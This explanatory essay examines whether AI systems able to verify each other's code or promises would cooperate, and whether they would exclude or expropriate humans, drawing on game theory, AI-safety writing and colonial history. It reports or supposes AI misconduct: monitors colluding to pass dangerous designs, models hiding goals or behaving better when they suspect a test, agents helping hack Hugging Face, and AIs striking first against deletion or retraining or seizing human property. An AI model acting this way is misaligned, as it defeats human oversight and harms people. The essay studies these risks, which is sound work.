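The result changes if the newcomer cooperates anyway to try to win trust. The newcomer then gets 0 instead of the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation, while the strict program gets 5 and so benefits from being unable to read the newcomer.

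A less strict program might do better. Suppose that some unreadable players reciprocate, as the newcomer does, and the rest always defect. A program that cooperates with all of them gets 3 points from each reciprocator and 0 from each defector, while the strict program gets 1 from every player. The less strict program therefore scores higher if more than a third of the unreadable players reciprocate. But other defectors could respond by making their own code unreadable, which would lower that share. Trusting unreadable players would be hard to sustain unless something other than choice made them unreadable.

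### When programs see only part of each other

Parties rarely have full access to each other's code. A company may let outsiders question its AI system while keeping its inner workings secret. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program only partial information about its opponent. They used eight short programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and the strict and lenient programs described above.

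The researchers varied transparency and caution. Transparency ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At 0, a program learns nothing about which of the eight programs it faces, and at 1 it knows exactly. Caution had nine levels. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 80 per cent to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it could identify it. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but they create the same dilemma. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that scored well became more common.

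Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and information based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold for cooperation was only 0.14. Programs that demanded certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate, so a society of very cautious systems could exclude a partner that was only slightly hard to read.

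The exact thresholds are specific to these eight programs and should not be applied to real AI systems. They also depend on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Both players in each game received information under the same rules, so the experiments do not directly test what happens when only one player is easy to read.

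Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between AI systems as a danger. Many safety methods use one system to check another, and two systems that could rely on each other might agree to hide a problem from the people in charge. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest controlling how much AI systems can learn about one another. This would also make honest agreements between the systems harder.

### Language models as readers

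A program can also judge another by simulating it rather than searching for proofs about it. Two programs that do this could simulate each other forever, unless a small fraction of the time they act without simulating. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and find simulation-based programs more robust, because such programs respond in the same way to any two programs that behave the same.

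A language model can also predict what a program will do by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested models on 239 programs that people had written for repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84.2 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with gibberish.

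A newer model would probably score higher, but even a small error rate matters if a system cooperates only when it is nearly certain. This task was also easier than the real game because the programs responded to their partner's past moves and did not inspect its code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. They made ten runs of ten rounds, telling some agents to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some to maximize their score. After each round, the agents could read their opponent's last program and revise their own. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the agents were mostly adjusting to what they had already seen, so a track record partly replaced inspection.

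The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. When the researchers modelled which types would spread in a larger population, cooperative and deceptive agents were both stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but pure score-maximizers took over in a second game, where players moved around a grid collecting coins. Readable code did not guarantee cooperation, even among agents built on the same model.

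Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, wrote nine strategies in plain English rather than code and had Claude Opus 4.6 decide how each would treat the others. In each game, one player read the other's strategy, then either split a sum of money equally or kept it all. Strategies that shared with cooperative players but not with exploiters did best. Four of the nine kept all the money when paired with the strategy that always shared.

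A language model can understand a strategy however its author words it, which largely removes CliqueBot's problem, but it can also misread the strategy. In this game, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, so it lost about five times as much when another player misjudged it as when it misjudged another player. A player therefore has a strong interest in being easy to understand, whatever its intentions.

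Glass considers formal proof "hopeless in practice" for ordinary programs written by an opponent who may be trying to deceive. He cites a 2013 tournament in which entrants could read each other's code, but the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

### Can anyone read a neural network?

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. None of these numbers corresponds to a rule such as "cooperate if the other cooperates". In a post on the forum LessWrong, Marcellino doubts for this reason that superintelligent systems could prove anything about one another. One commenter questions whether systems that advanced would still be neural networks. They might not be, but developers would have to change how they build AI.

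*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) offers a version of the theory closer to neural networks. Each player chooses a number instead of a program. A higher number makes both players more likely to cooperate, though its effect on the other player depends on how closely the two are coupled. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each player starting with a 50% chance of cooperating, raising one's own chance by ten percentage points lowers one's expected payoff by about 0.15. The same rise in the other player's chance increases it by about 0.35. Cooperating more therefore raises a player's expected payoff when the other player responds more than three sevenths as strongly.

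In this model, players can learn to cooperate through trial and adjustment, without proofs. But when Todorov and colleagues let small neural networks learn the coupling as well, the networks reliably reached cooperation only if they started above the threshold. The model also assumes that each player has full access to the other's numbers and responds to them in a fixed way, but the main difficulty with real systems is working out what the numbers mean.

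CliqueBot's crude comparison is easy to carry out on neural networks, because a computer can check that two files of weights are identical without understanding either. Companies already run many copies of the same model, so these copies could in principle recognize each other this way. But two copies with different instructions may behave quite differently. Each would also need assurance that the file it inspected was the one actually running. Barasz and colleagues admit that their theory assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code.

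There is some evidence that access to the weights helps when networks are not identical. In March 2025 a group at Anthropic led by Samuel Marks reported that it had trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three that could examine its weights and training data all found it. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. But the successful teams had training data that a rival company would be unlikely to share, and finding one planted goal is much easier than showing that a model has no others.

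A more basic weakness of testing a model's behaviour is that a model that recognizes a test can behave well in it and differently elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information is useless if each player can change what its program will do in this way, without changing what the other player sees. The only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

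Language models sometimes recognize tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported training OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that models behaved better when they thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests.

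Researchers often rely on a model's written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, to find out what the model is doing. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, says that current training methods produce "illegible AI", which even its designers often cannot understand except through the chain of thought. He adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Other AI systems may become better than human researchers at interpreting weights, but a system that is hard for its own makers to read will probably also be hard for a rival's system to read.

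An AI system could avoid the problem by handing a particular decision to a short program that others can read, as the agents did in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games. The other side would then have to understand the program rather than the neural network. But it would also need to know that the network could not override the program or act through some other channel, and it could not learn this from the code alone.

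AI systems may also cooperate without verifying anything. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents helped hack Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. According to Levine, the goal came from another AI agent, not a human. Duclaux and colleagues mention that some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which looks irrational if each agent cared only about its own result. Investigators worked out what had happened largely by reading the agents' chains of thought.

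## Would AI systems that can verify one another leave humans out?

AI systems that could check one another's promises might be able to divide up resources and settle disputes without fighting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this peace would not extend to humans. In point 34 of his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he imagines 20 superintelligences, systems far more capable than any human, that have different goals and share the world with humanity. He thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

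With the missing steps filled in from related writing, the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can bind themselves to agreements with one another cheaply.
2. Humans cannot join those agreements.
3. AI systems gain by leaving humans out.
4. A line between AI systems and humans is stable, so a system that helps to take humans' property does not put its own at risk.

If all four are true, AI systems could have a reliable law of their own and still take everything humans own.

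### Merging in place of law

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had been thinking about the first premise for years. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble getting managers to serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to two AI systems than to companies, because the systems could create a third AI to act for both.

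He developed the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), where the systems merge by combining their utility functions. A utility function assigns a score to every possible outcome. If one system scores outcomes by the number of telescopes and another by the number of factories, the merged system could maximize a weighted sum of the two, with more weight for the system that contributed more to the merger.

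In point 35 of his list, Yudkowsky describes a deal between AI systems that humans would not notice. One system designs microscopic machines and secretly wants as many staples as possible. Another checks the designs for its human owners and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design.

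Dai was partly answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had proposed that humans should worry less about what AI systems want and more about what law they follow. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson (2009) compared living among much more capable robots to "choosing a nation in which to retire". Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. He thought humans could live comfortably on their savings if the robots used the same law with humans as among themselves.

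Dai replied that systems able to merge would have no reason to use law to keep the peace among themselves, let alone law they shared with humans. Preserving human legal institutions for their sake would then probably be futile. He may be right about systems that can merge completely. If agreements merely become easier to make, though, ordinary contracts and courts could still be useful for the many small deals that don't justify a merger.

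Dai also saw a problem for developers who want to keep control of their systems. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that does not, so other AI systems might prefer less obedient partners. The obedient system would be a little like an Indian prince who could not deal officially even with a neighboring prince because he answered to Britain.

### Why an AI system might fear being next

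Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, defends something close to Hanson's hope in *The case for AI property rights* (January 2026). He wants AI systems to have the right to earn wages and own property, so that they come to depend on the same legal system as humans.

Assadi begins with Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the biggest reason they don't is that people elsewhere would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. AI systems that took humans' property would create the same fear among themselves.

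In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi explains to the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan which AI systems would fear the seizure of human property. Suppose there are weak, medium and strong systems, and the strong ones propose to take the property of humans, who no longer do useful work. The weak systems still work, but better ones will eventually replace them. The weak systems will then be living on their savings, as the humans were, and the strong ones will have already agreed to take property from those who no longer do useful work.

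His main historical evidence is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and seized grain from peasants. Industrial output fell by about 80 per cent. A civil war caused some of that collapse, and the Bolsheviks threatened nearly everybody's property, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when a majority robs only one group.

Assadi recognizes that AI systems might agree on a different rule that protects only one supreme AI, only systems with a superhuman ability to coordinate, or only AIs.

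Assadi concedes that property law would not restrain a single supreme AI, which would have no equals. Such a system might emerge if AI could improve its own software quickly enough. He uses *r* for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress can sustain itself if *r* is above 1, but dies out if it is below 1. He thinks *r* may recently have had an even chance of being above 1, but expects it to be lower when the supply of chips is fixed. He puts the chance of runaway improvement at 5 to 10 per cent.

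Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the possibility more seriously in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the question hard, but find it plausible that one AI would dominate its competitors. If Dai is right about merging, AI systems could also become dominant together, without any one of them getting ahead of the others.

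### Would the agreements really be cheap?

A rule that protected only super-coordinators would need an admission standard. A system would qualify if it and other systems could verify each other's promises.

Assadi doubts that AI systems will be good enough at this to do without ordinary law. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree because they hide information from each other or cannot commit themselves to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries both know that the stronger would win a war four times out of five. They could avoid the war by drawing lots with the same odds. But if the stronger country lost the draw, it could attack anyway. The weaker country would then have to win both the draw and the war to stay independent, a 4 per cent chance, so it has little reason to agree to the draw.

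AI systems might solve this by reading each other's code, but today's neural networks are very hard to read. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023), a LessWrong post, compares the idea to humans coordinating by looking at one another's brain scans. Assadi considers a "treaty bot" more promising. This is an AI that the parties build together to enforce their agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it properly. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AI systems could redesign themselves to be easier to read, because they would benefit greatly from being able to trust one another reliably.

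To leave humans out, AI systems would only need to trust one another more than they can trust humans. The conquistadors AI Impacts describes succeeded even while fighting one another, so humans could lose out even if AI systems are mediocre at making agreements.

Assadi's point about inspecting treaty bots does help his case in another way. If some AI systems could not safely inspect a treaty bot, they would fail the admission standard along with humans. They would then have their own reason to defend a simpler law that did not depend on inspection.

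### Could humans still join simpler agreements?

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans have little to offer in a treaty and could not safely join one. If an AI proposed that both sides oversee the building of a new AI they could both trust, humans could not, in their view, design a trustworthy one or tell an honest proposal from a deceptive one.

Assadi replies that people need not understand the most advanced agreements to benefit from basic ones. A man selling ice cream on a beach has none of Amazon's software and probably doesn't understand its corporate structure, but Amazon does not take his cart. Assadi also borrows the researcher Katja Grace's argument that humans don't trade with ants mainly because ants cannot understand an offer. A million ants could clean the insides of pipes if someone could explain the job and the pay, but people can't talk to ants as they already can to AI systems.

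Filan was not fully persuaded, because AI systems might develop ways of cooperating as far beyond human trade as trade is beyond ants. Explaining even a simple task to a human might then be more trouble than it was worth. Assadi answered that some AI systems would probably miss out on each such advance too, and that humans might be able to upgrade themselves.

A bigger weakness of the beach example is that the ice cream seller is safe partly because Amazon does not run the police. In Bengal in the 1760s, the East India Company had its own army, and its agents forced weavers to sell their cloth below the market price, even though the weavers understood trade perfectly well. Once AI systems were much more powerful than humans, they would enforce property law, including against themselves.

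Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They cannot say when or how the human residents would take over, but they are confident the arrangement would not last.

### Would leaving humans out pay?

A simple calculation helps explain why the two sides disagree. Suppose humans own a share *h* of the world's wealth and a number of equally rich AI systems own the rest. The systems can take the humans' share without a fight and divide it equally. Afterwards, each has a probability *p* of losing everything, because the others have learned to rob. If the systems care only about their expected wealth, they gain from the theft when *p* is smaller than *h*, however many systems there are.

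If humans own 80 per cent of the world, an AI system should join in stealing it unless it thinks its chance of being the next victim is above 80 per cent, but if humans own 1 per cent, a chance just above 1 per cent is enough to deter it. Yudkowsky and Soares are considering the first case when they doubt that AI systems would go along with a "joint hallucination" in which "slow-moving, stupid primates" control almost everything. Assadi expects AI systems to earn most of the world's property eventually, and by then they would give up little by leaving humans alone. Humans would own the most at the beginning, although AI systems would also be least able to steal it then.

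The calculation leaves out other losses that AI systems could suffer if they robbed humans. Humans could damage valuable things while losing a fight, as insurgents often do. Filan and Assadi also discussed a workforce in which the strongest AI systems do 60 per cent of the work, weaker ones do 40 per cent and humans do none. If the strongest systems robbed the humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages.

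Filan objected that the strong systems could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker systems might destroy their data centres first. He added that an economy will probably always need small, cheap models for repetitive work, so the strong systems would have to build replacements.

### Is a line between AI systems and humans stable?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could consistently respect the property of other AIs but not of humans. In their comparison, a farmer takes eggs from his hen, and his neighbours do not conclude that he will rob them. Some AI systems might also be able to inspect each other's minds directly, so they would not have to guess whether to trust a partner from how it had treated humans.

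Farmers take eggs from hens, but hens have never legally owned their eggs. In Assadi's proposal, humans and AI systems would hold shares and land under the same law, so taking that property from humans would look more like one farmer stealing from another.

History suggests that a shared legal system is not enough to protect everyone under it. In 1942 the American government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them citizens, and many lost their farms and shops. Other Americans kept investing because they could see that the policy did not cover them.

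Slave societies kept such a line in place for much longer. In the American South before the Civil War, courts enforced contracts and land titles among white people, who also bought and sold millions of black people. White planters had no reason to fear being enslaved next, because the law reserved slavery for people of African descent and passed it from mother to child. Free black people did have good reason to be afraid, since kidnappers sold some of them into slavery, and in 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not be American citizens. Like Assadi's weak AI systems, they could see that they might be next but lacked the power to change the rule. Assadi's argument therefore holds only if the frightened systems are numerous or useful enough for the strong ones to care.

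Assadi thinks "AIs versus humans" would be an odd line for AI systems to choose, because most ways of dividing the world never lead to war. But he worries that people could make this division stand out by keeping AI systems as property. In 1804, after a slave revolt had won Haiti its independence, its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there. Even then the line was not purely racial, since Haiti's 1805 constitution barred white people from owning property but exempted some Germans and Poles, and it declared that all Haitians would be known as black.

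Filan also asked why humans eat pigs if they should worry that AI systems will one day treat humans the same way. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about that possibility, and that animals don't respect anyone's rights in return. But people who work on AI risk think about it often, and Filan believes that most of them are not vegetarians. Assadi, a former vegetarian, said he might reconsider. This is not very encouraging for humans, since it suggests that even people who understand the argument about precedents seldom act on it.

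Humans could be harder to exclude if they work in the same organizations as AI systems. A law against human property would also hurt the AI systems in companies with human managers and shareholders. Assadi expects a long period of such cooperation because AI abilities are so uneven. He wrote in January 2026 that the best systems struggled to book flights and could not fully replace junior programmers. Newer systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the period may be shorter than he expected.

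A company with both human and AI managers may also be less attractive to AI systems that want to verify their partners, because they might be able to verify the AI managers but not the human ones. The company would then have a reason to keep humans out of important decisions, but less reason to take away their shares. Foreign shareholders in Egyptian companies similarly blurred the distinction between Egyptian and foreign parties in the Mixed Courts, but this did not give Egypt control of those courts.

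### What each side takes from colonial history

One reader replied to Dai's 2019 post with an analogy aimed at Hanson. The reader imagined a Native American prophet who expects his people to benefit from whatever laws keep the peace among Europeans by registering as a nation, signing treaties and relying on the balance of power. The reader thought this hope would have been disastrous, because Europeans divided up other people's countries even while constantly fighting one another.

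The Cherokee came close to trying the prophet's plan, and the American government still drove them west. Assadi argues that removing them was a mistake even from a selfish American perspective. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming, which Assadi thinks would have let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land. The United States could then have got most of the rest through what he calls a "semi-coerced sale". When Andrew Jackson broke the government's promises, tribes further west learned not to trust American offers, and the later wars cost more.

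Assadi may be right about the total losses, but the people who gained did not have to bear them. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, while soldiers and settlers fought the later wars hundreds of miles away. Assadi describes the same problem in slavery, where each owner took the profit and his neighbours shared the danger of a revolt. An AI system that robbed humans could likewise keep the property while all the other AI systems lived with the precedent it had set.

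One theft might also make the next more likely. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of taking some human property. With a hundred independent systems, the chance that at least one would is about 39 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and hoped that AI systems would police one another, as the American government should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.

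He also points out that conquerors seldom took everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian royal houses, including Hyderabad's, kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. But the ruler of Hyderabad had no standing in international law, so keeping his property did not place him among the states that made the rules. Hanson's retirees could live well in a similar position, but only as long as the robots did not change the law.

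Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything served the conquerors' interests. British colonists arrived in the early nineteenth century with far better technology, and he says they could not negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. By that reasoning, the Tasmanians failed a test of government much like Westlake's. Assadi expects humans to fare better than the Tasmanians because humans and AI systems would start out under the same law. But the British did find Tasmanians to negotiate with. In the early 1830s a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the surviving bands to move to Flinders Island, where many of them died. Several historians believe he had promised they could go home.

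## Could humans qualify, or be admitted without qualifying?

The Tasmanians who trusted Robinson could not check his promise beforehand or punish him for breaking it. Humans dealing with a society of AI systems might be just as helpless, and the AI systems would have their own doubts about human promises. Before admitting humans to their agreements, the AI systems might insist on a decision process they could read, or settle for a commitment they could check in advance. Or they might deal only with parties strong enough to enforce a bargain and with enough to lose by breaking one.

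### How a person, a company and a state would do

A person would fail a test of readability. Nobody can tell from a brain scan whether a woman will repay a loan in ten years, and she may not know herself. She can still make a commitment that others can check, for example by giving money to a third party who will release it once the other side has done its work. The other side then has to check only that the money is there. A court can also hold her to a contract by seizing her house. But she cannot make a strong AI system keep its side, so she depends on whoever controls the courts.

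A company is somewhat easier to inspect. It has a charter, accounts and minutes, and it could let an AI system go through its email. But its directors can change their minds, and its owners can replace the directors. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Other AI systems might find its managers easier to inspect than human ones, but the owners could presumably still replace them.

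A state publishes its constitution and laws, so outsiders know roughly what its officials may do, though they can't be sure who will win the next election. It can also let inspectors in. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. Neither side had to know what the other was thinking. States also have the most power to enforce a bargain, since they have armies and can cut off a data centre's electricity. But no court can reliably hold a state to its own bargains. In 2019, ten years after the inspectors left the Russian factory, the United States withdrew from the treaty that had first sent them there, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

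Humans would fail any test that required others to be able to read their minds, but they could pass many that required only commitments others can check. In the simulations of partly transparent programs, moderately cautious players cooperated without full information, so AI systems might not need to insist on the stricter test.

### Why an AI system might doubt a human offer

Human promises are harder for today's AI systems to believe because humans have an unusual advantage over them. *Being honest with AIs*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that humans control much of what an AI system sees and remembers. Developers also routinely test their systems on invented situations. An AI system that receives a generous offer from its developer may reasonably suspect another test.

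According to Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, an AI that is unsure whether humans will keep their side of a deal needs better terms to make up for the risk. If it expected humans to honour one promise in four, it would want roughly four times as much in return. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* tries to reduce this doubt by giving companies rules that would let models trust their honest offers. Such rules would do little until a company had followed them for years, including when lying would be convenient.

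*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* discusses deals in which an AI works safely for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans pay it later. Before paying, humans would check that the AI had kept its side and would spend the payment acceptably. The second condition leaves a lot to human judgment, like Britain's promise to close its courts in China "when she is satisfied". *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. These are easier to trust but can cover only modest bargains.

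### Many small contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein think modest bargains might be enough to keep the peace. Their model treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. Under present law an AI system is its developer's property, and the developer will want to delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from the developer's, which gives the system a reason to strike first. The table shows one player's payoff.

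| | The other attacks | The other keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Keep the peace | 0 | 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects humans to delete it.

A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein find it fragile. In their example, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. Neither side then gains by changing its move. But if an unopposed attack were worth only 3,999, no version of the right would keep the peace. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make obedience better than fighting, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

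Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then trade a vaccine for some computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. A contract not to fight would be useless, since the winner could destroy the courts. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from an unopposed attack.

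Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects an attack does better to attack too. Peace is therefore fragile unless trade is worth far more than the minimum. On their figures, a player who expects to earn 5,001 from trade should trade only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the other side will too. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of about one in six is enough.

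They also leave out the chance that trade will end, so they are too optimistic when they write that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges. If each exchange has a 0.06 per cent chance of being the last, the expected total from trade never rises above 5,000, however long the players are willing to wait. These numbers are only illustrative, and humans and AIs might make billions of exchanges. But the argument works only if both sides expect trade to last.

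It would last only as long as humans had something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays a slower accountant $300, because doing them herself would mean giving up $500 in fees. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire humans to maintain its servers, since humans can live without chips. But humans need energy, so an AI short of energy might not hire them, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to take the power supply and let people starve. Assadi's case for shared property law is stronger here because it does not depend on human labour staying valuable.

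Because the model has only one AI player, it can't show whether AI systems would let humans into the agreements they make with one another. Siam traded with Britain under a treaty for decades without becoming its equal. In this proposal, humans decide whom to admit, and on strict terms. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their affairs private, because each could make humans less safe.

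### When one side is getting stronger

Such terms are hard to agree on while the balance of power is changing. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from a case in which each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original total from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than that.

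Now suppose that the AI systems' chance of winning will soon rise to 90 per cent. War would then be worth 72 per cent to them and 8 per cent to humans, so humans could hope to keep 28 per cent at most. Humans who see this coming may prefer to fight now, when they can still expect 40 per cent. The AI systems could promise not to use their future strength, but nothing would force them to keep that promise. The AI systems might also strike first because they expect humans to attack early. Goldstein compares this with Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons.

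Some bargains make the problem worse because they shift the balance of power. If AI systems accept an off switch, they become weaker in every later negotiation, and if humans let them improve themselves a little, they become a little stronger. Even a compromise on either question therefore gives the side that loses power a reason to refuse.

Goldstein's most direct remedy is to limit how fast AI abilities grow. This would remove much of the reason to fight early, but the companies and governments that build AI would first have to trust one another to keep to the limit. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. In human wars, both sides have cities and civilians to protect, so each can spare the other's in the hope that its own will be spared. AI systems may have neither, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. A territory would at least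 give both sides a border to respect.

He also suggests building AI systems with very different designs, so that they find it hard to act together. This might protect humans better than any treaty, but it would prevent many of the honest agreements that make a society of AI systems attractive.

### Sending an AI to negotiate

Humans could send their own AI systems to negotiate for them and to inspect a treaty bot, the jointly built AI that would enforce an agreement, much as people hire a lawyer when they cannot understand a contract. But they would have to trust these systems. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It that humans cannot tell an honest design from a cheating one. If that is right, humans probably cannot judge the AI that inspects the design either.

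Humans could hire several inspectors from rival developers and pay a reward for every back door they find. An inspector that kept quiet would then risk losing the reward to a competitor. This works as long as the inspectors cannot agree to stay silent, and such an agreement becomes much easier if they can verify one another's promises. Humans could also plant back doors of their own to see whether the inspectors report them, which would expose a careless inspector but not one that recognized the test.

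A simpler enforcer would avoid some of this trouble. A person can easily read a short program that releases a payment when a shipment arrives. Such a program could handle a sale of computer chips, but it could hardly enforce a promise not to build dangerous weapons.

### Could an obedient AI keep a promise?

Even a perfectly faithful delegate might be a poor partner. Dai made this point about AI systems that merge in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, but obedience to a human owner can also make a delegate's ordinary promises unreliable.

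Suppose two AI systems agree to share a power station for ten years, and one of them is a delegate that obeys a human owner. In the third year, the owner tells the delegate to cut off the other system's power. If the delegate refuses, the owner retrains it. The other system can foresee this, so it should trust the delegate no more than it trusts the owner. Reading the delegate's code would only confirm that it obeys. Its obedience, which makes it safe for its owner, could therefore disqualify it as a partner.

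The owner could give up control of the AI for the length of the agreement. Egypt gave up similar control over the judges of its Mixed Courts, which helped creditors trust the courts. Giving up control of an AI is more dangerous, because owners want to be able to change it mainly in case they have built it badly. If they had, they could not fix the mistake for ten years.

Giving up some control might be enough. The agreement could let the owner change the delegate only with the consent of the other party or an independent judge. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that would carry out a state's instructions unless these would breach a particular treaty. Other states would still need to know that the agent they had inspected was the one in use, and that the government did not have a less restricted one elsewhere.

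Dai's objection is strongest against mergers and long-term promises that depend entirely on what the delegate will do. If the owner has already put the money in an account that neither side can access, an obedient AI can negotiate the sale as well as any other AI.

### Membership without a test

An AI society could admit humans by status, simply because they were human or had been members when the rules began. The law already treats newborn babies this way. A baby can own a house even though she cannot read a contract or keep a promise, and the law protects her property, usually through a guardian. Resolution 1514 did something like this when it dropped readiness as a condition of independence. But humans admitted by status could still have no say in the rules. They could keep their property while others made the decisions, as a guardian does for a baby.

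Humans would want membership to depend on status rather than skill, and weaker AI systems might too, because a test of skill could exclude them next. The strongest systems would have the least reason to agree, unless their makers had successfully trained them to care about people. They would also be the ones with the power to break the rule. Former colonies had votes in the UN General Assembly by 1960, but weak AI systems might have none.

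The best time to adopt such a rule is probably while humans still control the courts and the electricity supply, because they could then make it a condition of the AI systems' own rights. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting those rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Doing so would show that humans meant to cooperate, because they would be giving up AI labor they could have taken by force.

But Salib and Goldstein also expect humans to override AI rights after a frightening attack, and they think this would matter less morally than overriding human rights. An AI system that knew this would have reason to doubt that humans would respect its rights. Salib and Goldstein could answer that humans would normally keep their word because trade was profitable, but then trade, more than the grant of rights, would be the reason to trust humans.

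Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep a deal it made when it was young and weak. They also don't expect training in honesty to solve the problem. Evolution gave humans appetites that once helped them reproduce, and those appetites later led humans to invent ice cream. Training an AI to keep its deals could likewise produce some strange preference that no longer protected anyone.

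Human rules sometimes outlast the power behind them. In 1787 the small American states could refuse to join the union, so they obtained equal votes in the Senate. Delaware, with about a million people, still has as many senators as California, with about 39 million. The large states depend on the same constitution, which does not allow a state's equal vote to be taken away without its consent. A rule that protected humans would have a better chance of lasting if AI systems also relied on it and could not change it without human agreement.

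New Zealand's early history is less encouraging. In 1840, when Māori greatly outnumbered European settlers, Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which guaranteed Māori possession of their lands. In 1877, when settlers were a large majority, the chief justice called the treaty a "simple nullity" as a transfer of sovereignty because, he said, Māori had never had a political body capable of making one. Britain had not required Māori to meet that test when it wanted their signatures. In 1975 parliament set up a tribunal to hear claims under the treaty, but by then Māori had lost most of their land.
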